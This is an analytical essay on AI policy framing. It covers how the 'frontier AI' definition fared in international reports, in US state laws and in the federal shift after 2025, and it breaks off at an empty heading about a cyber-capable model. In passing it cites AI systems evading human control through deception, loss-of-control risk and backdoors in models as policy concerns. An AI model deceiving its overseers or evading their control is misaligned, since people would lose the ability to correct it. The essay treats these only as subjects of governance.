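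The New Delhi summit is evidence against the report's influence on diplomacy. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase the 2026 edition, but the governments there signed a declaration that did not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

Haas's comparison between places with and without an active community doesn't provide much evidence of the report's influence either. New York and Illinois legislators wrote loss of control into laws in 2026, when the United States had no seat on the panel. They copied the text of California's statute, which companies already had to follow. That statute seems to have mattered much more to them than a seat on the panel.

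### The climate panel and the UN's AI panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, is the obvious model for a scientific body that advises governments. Its first chairman was Bert Bolin, the meteorologist whom Knaggård described as a problem broker. Like the International AI Safety Report, the IPCC avoids prescribing policy, but governments have far more control over what it publishes, since their delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line.

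| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | The Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Countries behind it | 195 member governments | 29 with a nominee in 2026 | All UN members, through the Assembly |
| Who controls the text | Authors, with governments approving the summary | The writers and the chair | The panel's members |
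| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets a government weaken sentences it dislikes, but it also makes the approved text hard for that government to disown. The International AI Safety Report gave up this advantage in return for speed and independence. A climate assessment takes years, and findings about AI can go out of date sooner than that. The 2026 report noted that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, a figure that newer models had far exceeded by the end of the year.

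The UN panel addresses some possible complaints about the AI Safety Report's membership and scope. The General Assembly created it in resolution 79/325, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Its 40 members come from all the UN's regions, serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies (CADE, 2026). An account from Mila describes the panel's work as a common baseline for all governments, not only those of the handful of countries that develop AI.

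The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published on 1 July, states that the panel's members had full discretion over its content. It covers seven areas, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security. Governments received it days before their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The next annual report is due before a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

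Bengio also co-chairs the UN scientific panel, so agreement between its report and the AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Those two sources of harm correspond to two of the three risk categories in the AI Safety Report.

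His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, identified a different cause, saying that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". On her account, the problem is who is pushing the technology and why, and testing models before release would do little about that.

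## Rival definitions of the AI problem, and the evidence on framing

Several definitions of the AI problem compete with the frontier one. Some people see the problem as a few companies' control of the technology, and Maria Ressa's complaint about the forces driving AI fits this definition. Others see it as discrimination, competition with China, lost jobs or harm to children.

### Five competitors

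| Name | Boundary test | Harm | Causal story | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and other present harms | Use of AI in decisions about people, whatever the model's size | Unfair refusals, wrongful arrests, loss of privacy | Organisations rely on systems that repeat past bias, and nobody checks them | Notice, bias tests, limits on particular uses |
| The AI race with China | Which country holds the chips and models | Loss of economic and military advantage | A rival state sets out to overtake the United States | Subsidies at home, export controls abroad |
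| Corporate concentration | Control of computing power, data and customers | Dependence on a few firms, which also gain political influence | Firms use their hold on infrastructure to keep others dependent | Competition law, public oversight |
| Job losses | Occupations that employers can automate | Unemployment, lower pay | Employers automate to cut costs | Income support, retraining, taxes on automation |
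| Child protection | Products that children use | Self-harm, sexual exploitation, dependence on chatbots | Companies design for engagement without adequate safeguards | Age limits, crisis procedures, liability |

States passed laws in response to AI's present harms well before anyone regulated frontier models. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes four of these laws from 2019 to 2022, covering pretrial release in Idaho, hiring in Illinois, and insurance pricing and facial recognition in Colorado. The EU's rules for high-risk uses follow the same logic. People who define the AI problem as present harms often include more than bias. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites automated scams against older Americans and environmental damage that falls disproportionately on Black communities.

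The China definition treats the danger as the possibility that America might fall behind China. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) quotes a congressional task force that in 2020 called losing the AI contest a "significant economic and national security threat". This definition supports both spending and restrictions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised American chip factories, and the Biden administration's export controls of January 2025 restricted where companies could send advanced models. People who hold this definition tend to see rules for American developers as a drawback.

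Critics of corporate concentration worry about who owns the infrastructure. Leach quotes a 2023 argument by Amba Kak and colleagues that nearly all start-ups, and even AI research labs, depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and customers. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* quotes Meredith Whittaker, head of the messaging service Signal, and others warning that such companies could "set the policy agenda for AI". These critics have relied mostly on competition laws written for other markets. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, regulates large online platforms and dates from shortly before ChatGPT's release.

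AI's effect on jobs is a common worry, but it has led to little legislation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work and an unmet demand for government action. Showing people competing political narratives about AI and the economy shifted their policy preferences as expected, but made them less willing to take political action, measured by whether they signed online petitions. Politicians may therefore have little to gain by making the issue more prominent.

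Child protection has moved faster. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and adds safeguards for minors. Some critics apply similar concerns to adults. Goanta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that people overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills.

Evidence could settle some disputes about these harms more easily than others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about human extinction or job losses differed mainly over forecasts and causes, but disagreements about AI companions were much more about values and definitions. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner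 was the kind of good that people should be measuring, though he did not dispute that a chatbot could reduce measured loneliness. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but legislators who ask for more research on companion apps may face the same disagreement afterwards.

Governments can use more than one definition. Illinois regulated AI in job interviews in 2019 and frontier models in 2026, and the EU's AI Act covers both high-risk uses and systemic risk. Lawmakers have more often added the frontier definition to the others than replaced them with it.

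### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics think that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from its present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gina Helfrich's objection to the term "frontier AI" is part of the same wider argument. The argument assumes that attention is limited, so that each hour or headline spent on extinction leaves one fewer for problems such as biased hiring software.

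*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this on 10,800 members of the public between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines. "Significant" means significant at the 5% level after adjusting for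 the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale, significant | – | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale, significant; +0.31 on a 1–10 scale |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale, significant | – | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale; +0.14 on a 1–10 scale |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale |
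| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Only one result, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, though Study 3 was an imperfect replication because it had no British participants. The experiments are good evidence against a large, consistent effect on public concern, but they do not rule out a small one. They also tested a single exposure to a few headlines, whereas people have been reading about AI and extinction for years.

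A more important limit is that Hoes and Gilardi did not test how officials divide their time, money or staff. The public can become more worried about two dangers at once, but a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings.

Other evidence suggests that distraction is most plausible inside organisations with a fixed budget or a single mandate. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly dropped its work on bias when it changed its name, and the International AI Safety Report removed its section on bias when it narrowed its scope. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. A frame can therefore affect what a government does even if it has little effect on what the public thinks about bias.

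The argument is weaker when applied to legislatures. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on other AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. Of the six US Senate hearings that Leach studied, held in 2023 and 2024 when warnings about extinction were prominent, one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. Leach concludes that senators neglected present harms, but mainly blames speculative promises about AI's benefits. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

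Economic and geopolitical goals also compete with present harms for officials' attention. *Looking through a policy window* reports that US officials addressed social and ethical questions in federal documents from 2016 to 2020, but fitted them into a traditional innovation strategy.

Some advocates now think talk of extinction is a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for advocacy groups or think tanks, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their advice on jobs is also in some tension with Battiston and colleagues' finding that political arguments about AI and the economy made people less likely to act.

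### What moves legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one of the few experiments on legislators themselves. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition with China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control message only described the think tank.

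Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information raised it about as much. Economic messages were as effective as ethical ones among legislators of both parties. Legislators from states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, as were those from legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

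This is encouraging for anyone promoting a new definition, since no frame had a built-in advantage. But a click is a small commitment, and if few legislators responded to the control message, a 30% increase may be only a few more. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release and its stories did not include a catastrophe, so it provides no direct evidence on how legislators respond to the frontier definition.

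To study whether the public influences which frames politicians use, Schiff (2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets by members of Congress. In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22% more tweets on AI than usual. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation and the economy, 13% for ethics and 4% for international competition, but the last two were not statistically significant.

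The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years. Members seem to have taken up the subject without following the public. Academics and campaigners may have persuaded them, though the study did not test this. The non-significant result is weak evidence that the public had no influence, since Congress posted only about two ethics tweets a week. Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of cause and effect, and notes that people who tweet about AI are not typical of the public.

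The rise in ethics tweets may matter more for problem definition than the lack of a link to public opinion. The term "frontier AI" also reached officials largely through experts. If a definition can spread in Congress without much public pressure, we can't tell from polls showing that voters care more about jobs than extinction which of the two Congress will act on.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue

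Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates over the four state laws. They identify four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

The survey found more agreement between the parties than later politics might suggest. Given two views to choose from, 73% of respondents said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and the risks easy enough to address. The figure was 76% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans. The parties disagreed much more about remedies and uses. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.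 Only 129 legislators responded, about 2% of those invited. They came from 44 states, but not from California, which later strongly influenced frontier AI law.

Changing how a problem is defined can save a bill. In Idaho, supporters of a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this or said that the existing bail system was worse. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept public access to information about it, and passed the bill unanimously.

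The other states provide useful contrasts:

- Illinois required employers in 2019 to tell job applicants about AI analysis of their video interviews and get their consent, and both parties supported the bill. In 2021 an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.
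- Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition was stricter in some ways, since it paused new purchases by police and public schools. Six academics supported it. Companies that develop such tools opposed it, but the tools' users were divided, and some Republicans voted for it.

Businesses sometimes favored more regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft the Idaho bill because risk assessment software threatened its members' business. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching an issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of success. Supporters of the Idaho bill avoided an argument about race and criminal justice by presenting the bill as a matter of government use of technology.

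The frontier definition avoids several of these partisan triggers. It describes a new danger rather than an old dispute about race, academics often advocate it, and its usual remedy is disclosure. This may help explain why an earlier version of SB 53 passed the California Senate with no votes against it, and why a Republican and a Democrat sponsored a federal bill together.

Jacobson and colleagues warn, however, that such agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Some Republicans may accept disclosure because it prevents stronger rules, while some Democrats hope it will lead to them. Both sides can support the same definition until someone proposes licences or liability. The agreement could also end if a party leader adopts a rival definition, as the Trump administration's emphasis on competition with China suggests. Because Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, they cannot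 say how often partisan conflict stopped other bills.

### Did companies supply the definition?

A different explanation for the frontier definition's success is that it suited the AI industry. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) argue that large technology companies now influence all three of Kingdon's streams. In their account, the companies shape which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and advertising in the media. The companies make their own products look like the most practical solutions, because they already own the infrastructure. They also lobby, finance politicians and hire former officials.

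In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal and the same two colleagues add that these companies take part at every stage of policymaking and in many policy areas at once. They call such companies "super policy entrepreneurs", which can change how policy windows open. They present this as an ideal type and accept that political institutions still limit what companies can do.

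Several facts support the suspicion. A third of the people who wrote the July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation had company affiliations, and the British government's later definition closely resembled one from an industry body. Leach reports that 10 of 16 witnesses at the Senate hearings came from the technology industry, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 21. Of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 15 named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence. Their answers are informed opinions about how influence works, but they do not establish where a particular definition came from.

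Companies' usual arguments to legislators fit the theory less well, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to tell officials that its product might kill thousands of people. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples of corporate influence, and the most common narratives were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape".

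At the first Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", which is close to the opposite of the frontier definition. France and Germany took a similar position on the EU's AI Act after lobbying by their own AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the first major bill to use the frontier definition. They would have had little reason to do so if companies had invented the definition to protect themselves.

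The companies also disagreed. Anthropic supported SB 53 while several trade associations opposed it, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice while OpenAI and Google signed. NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, a feature on this research, concedes that big technology companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Alibaba, are not a uniform group. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did more than most to promote talk of frontier risks, are newer companies that depend on larger ones for money and computing power.

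Companies influenced the remedies more clearly than the definition of the harm. Sixteen of them accepted the frontier definition in Seoul, where the commitments were voluntary, and California's legislators weakened SB 53 to reduce opposition. The Senate hearings may also have narrowed the options. Industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, and Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen".

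The charge is more convincing if it does not require companies to have invented anything. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak or absent regulation, but also about regulation that emphasises some goals at the expense of others. A company could benefit from a definition written by sincere researchers if that definition kept officials away from subjects that threatened its profits more. Birhane and colleagues found that the most common kind of corporate influence, after narratives against regulation, was avoiding or disputing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The frontier definition covers none of those subjects, which gives companies a motive to prefer it. Showing that they acted on that motive would require evidence such as lobbying records in which they used frontier risk to argue against rules on those subjects.

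## Which framings survived the 2025 change of US administration

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. His officials later removed "safety" from the name of the federal body that tests AI models, and tried to stop states from regulating AI. But in July 2025 they published a strategy under which that body would test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. The new administration had no obligation to the people behind the earlier definition of the problem, so the fact that it kept parts of that definition is good evidence that they survived.

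### What Executive Order 14110 put in place

The text of Biden's order is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model". (In export control, dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses.) To qualify, a model needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would be. The order gave three examples:

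- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

Anderljung and colleagues had listed all three in their July 2023 paper, along with persuasive disinformation, which the order's definition left out. Adding safeguards didn't exempt a model, because the definition depended on what the model could do without them.

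Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held a model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until federal testing guidance was ready, these included the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or self-replication.

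The order required owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second to report the clusters' location and capacity. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster at that minimum would reach the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about 12 days. None of these reporting duties prevented a company from releasing a model.

The order gave much of the work on testing standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST also housed the new US AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's job as understanding and defining AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them.

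The eight guiding principles in Biden's executive order covered workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights as well as severe harm. Biden promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantages people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". Two definitions of the AI problem, catastrophic risk and present harms, therefore depended on a single executive order.

### Revocation, Paris and a new name

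According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump rescinded Biden's AI order through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". As the title suggests, he was repealing Biden's orders in bulk, so the repeal is weak evidence of what he thought of any particular part of the AI order.

Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in it. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or change whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

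Vice President JD Vance was more explicit at the Paris summit in February. He opened his speech by saying he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Later he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). He also warned other countries that an authoritarian partner would try to infiltrate and seize their information infrastructure. Vance rejected safety as the main subject of AI policy but accepted that hostile states were a danger.

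On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the centre would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.

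CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples. The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that testers can already show over those that researchers expect from later models. The centre's other new tasks included looking for backdoors in foreign models and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

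Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's list supports MacKenzie on the testing and Carvao on its purpose. The institute's role now also includes defending American companies against foreign rules, so it is no longer simply a safety institute, even if its staff run the same tests.

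### The Action Plan

The administration published its strategy on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the recommendations, which include a section on making the government a leader in "Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". The section warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks" through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would evaluate these systems in partnership with their developers.

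The administration gave a new reason for this testing, arguing that because the United States leads in AI, dangers in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Biden's order had already covered misuse by foreigners, but under the plan, testing American models would also provide intelligence about rivals. That gives a government preoccupied with China a reason to fund the work even if it trusts American developers.

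The plan also included research long associated with AI safety. It described the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and proposed a programme on interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, would lead the programme with help from CAISI. The stated worry was that nobody could rely on unpredictable systems in defence or other work where lives are at stake. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of annotations by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers welcomed this as a signal of demand from the national security agencies.

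A few proposals were stricter than voluntary testing. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the administration wanted to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wanted tighter enforcement of chip export controls. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about the spread of model weights, but the plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while leaving the decision to them.

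The administration redefined both the harm of AI bias and who was to blame for it. Biden's order addressed AI that deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. Under the plan, the government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". Computer Weekly reported that Trump signed a separate order on the same day requiring models to be neutral and nonpartisan. In Stone's terms, the story changed from an inadvertent cause, systems that repeat past unfairness, to an intentional one, people who insert their politics. Withers pointed out that, contrary to the new story, a model may pick up political leanings from its training data without anyone choosing them.

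The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the framework never specifically mentioned misinformation. That part of the instruction would therefore change little in the text, but it signaled that the government no longer accepted the term.

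### The campaign against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill, but Congress dropped it. The Action Plan then proposed limiting AI-related federal funds for states with burdensome rules, which Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS annotators, saw as a way to achieve something similar. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* counts at least two failed attempts at a moratorium before December 2025 and notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, helped stop them.

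On 11 December Trump turned to executive power. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out several lines of attack:

- The attorney general creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to some federal broadband money.
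- The Federal Communications Commission considers a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws.
- The president's advisers draft a proposal for Congress to override state laws more broadly.

The only state law Trump named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results. He did not mention California's SB 53, although Newsom had signed it less than three months earlier. SB 53 was still at risk because the Commerce Department had to look for disclosure duties that might violate the First Amendment. A federal disclosure standard would have required disclosure, as SB 53 does, but its purpose would have been to displace state laws, and a weak one could have left developers with fewer duties.

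The order also required the proposal to Congress to leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, and states' own purchases and use of AI. Catastrophic risk was not among these exemptions. The administration thus showed clearer support for child protection than for the frontier definition.

The White House sent its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. It wanted Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). It also opposed "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). The first recommendations concerned children. According to CSET, the only recommendation on frontier models was that the appropriate agencies should understand and plan for possible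 national security concerns.

CSET lists three things the White House thought states should not regulate: AI development, the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, and developers' liability when other people use their models unlawfully. The third conflicts with the July 2023 paper's account of what causes harm, which centres on developers. Under that limit, a state could punish someone who used a model in an attack, but not the company that released it without adequate checks.

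### What survived and why

The table compares the official texts. "Kept" means that the idea remained part of federal policy, even if its legal force changed.

| Framing | Under Biden | Under Trump, to March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" as a name | AI Safety Institute | "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" | Renamed |
| Frontier models | "Dual-use foundation model", with a definition | "Frontier AI systems", without one | Renamed |
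| Weapons and cyber risk | Weapons help and "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "Novel national security risks" | Kept |
| Loss of control | "Evasion of human control or oversight" | Not among the examples of "demonstrable risks" | Dropped |
| Interpretability and control research | A general mention of "AI's opacity and complexity" | A programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" | Kept |
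| Government evaluation | Federal testing guidance, with mandatory reporting of results | "Voluntary agreements with private sector AI developers" | Kept |
| Compute reporting | Mandatory above 10^26 operations | Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" | Dropped |
| Bias | AI that "deepens discrimination and bias" | AI with "top-down ideological bias" | Reversed |
| Misinformation | "Disinformation" listed as a societal harm | "Eliminate references to misinformation" | Dropped |

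National security best explains which harms survived. Weapons and cyberattacks fitted the administration's existing priorities, and the argument for interpretability was that military systems must be reliable. Loss of control fits less easily, because it can happen without an adversary. It survived only as a research problem, a search for backdoors in foreign systems, and a promise in the plan's introduction to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Britain similarly renamed its own institute but kept loss of control in its mission.

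Trump probably dropped compute reporting because it was compulsory. Security concerns cannot explain the decision. Biden had based the reporting on a defence statute, and officials learned from it who held the most powerful models and how well they guarded them, which a government worried about Chinese theft had good reason to want to know.

Testing may have survived because of continuity within government. CAISI inherited the institute's place in NIST, and CSIS reports that agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release were still in place in 2026. Continuing them was easier than building a new programme. Yet the January 2025 order had put all work done under Biden's order under review, and Withers recalled that it was initially unclear whether the institute would survive, so someone had to decide to keep it. Lutnick's announcement did not include the number of institute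 staff who remained, so the effect of staff continuity is hard to judge.

Testing also had support in Congress that did not depend on Biden. The House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) cites an earlier congressional report by a group that included the Democrat Ted Lieu. Many of the report's 89 recommendations, including one on advancing AI evaluations, matched the AI Action Plan.

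Low cost to companies explains well why voluntary testing and publicly funded research survived and mandatory reporting did not. It does not explain which harms the administration chose to address, since deleting words from a voluntary NIST framework saved companies almost nothing. The administration was also willing to impose costs on companies for other purposes, such as ensuring political neutrality in government contracts or limiting chip sales. It seems to have kept addressing the dangers it already regarded as national security issues, then ruled out most remedies that would bind AI developers.

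### Whether advocates chose the wrong allies

A month after the 2024 presidential election, Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Tech Policy Press) that AI safety advocates had put their own gains at risk. They pushed for regulation before the most dangerous capabilities existed, so voters would notice the costs long before any benefits. Some relied on the threat of AI-designed pathogens to make the danger vivid, and lost credibility when early evidence suggested the immediate risk was limited.

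Leicht also blamed the safety advocates' alliances. In Europe, they defended the whole AI Act alongside civil society groups whose demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill as an attempt to slow the adoption of AI. When advocates agreed with leading companies, critics accused them of helping those companies capture their regulators. Leicht thought Biden's order was at risk because advocates had failed to protect it from partisan attack, and that they should have concentrated on building and funding AI safety institutes.

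The prediction about Biden's order proved correct, and the renamed institute outlasted the reporting rules. The alliance argument is harder to confirm. Trump's complaint about "engineered social agendas" targeted the civil rights side of Biden's policy, so a narrower order would have given him less to attack. But the Action Plan's stated objection was to onerous regulation, which applied equally to the reporting duties that safety advocates wanted. Trump might also have revoked a narrow order simply because Biden had signed it.

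Six months later, the administration easily separated the two sets of concerns, keeping the warnings about weapons and reversing the policy on bias. If the alliance did any damage, it harmed the measure more than the definition of severe harm. Leicht's advice about institutions is better supported, although the American institute survived under a different name and with a narrower list of risks.

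Leicht doubted that the early campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely, because moderately harmful incidents would probably have drawn attention to the issue anyway. Leicht conceded that people who expect dangerous capabilities to arrive suddenly have a good counterargument, since there may then be no warning incident.

### Words without duties

Biden's order defined "dual-use foundation model" and tied a reporting duty to the term. The Trump administration used the more familiar word "frontier" but tied much less to it. The Action Plan uses the word to introduce a section on weapons but also one on free speech, and it says federal employees should have "frontier language models" as tools. CSIS found few concrete details about how the administration would carry out its plans for evaluation and interpretability. A term can spread easily when using it commits nobody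 to anything, so the survival of "frontier" is weak evidence that its promoters influenced policy.

The continued focus on weapons and cyber risk is weak evidence of AI safety researchers' influence, because governments worried about both long before "frontier AI" had a settled meaning. Loss of control was a concern more specific to these researchers, and the administration left it out of CAISI's examples of risks.

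The programme on interpretability and control is stronger evidence that a framing survived. AI safety researchers had promoted both subjects for years, and an administration openly hostile to the word "safety" asked a military agency to fund them. But the administration wanted the research so that the armed forces could use AI more fully, and the plan placed no requirements on developers that released models they did not understand.

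## How a focusing event shifted the federal definition toward cyber capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to release to the public, mainly because of how well the model could break into computers. Eight weeks later President Trump signed an executive order that lets the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". The order gave the administration its own definition of dangerous AI, after it had scrapped Biden's.

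### What Mythos could do

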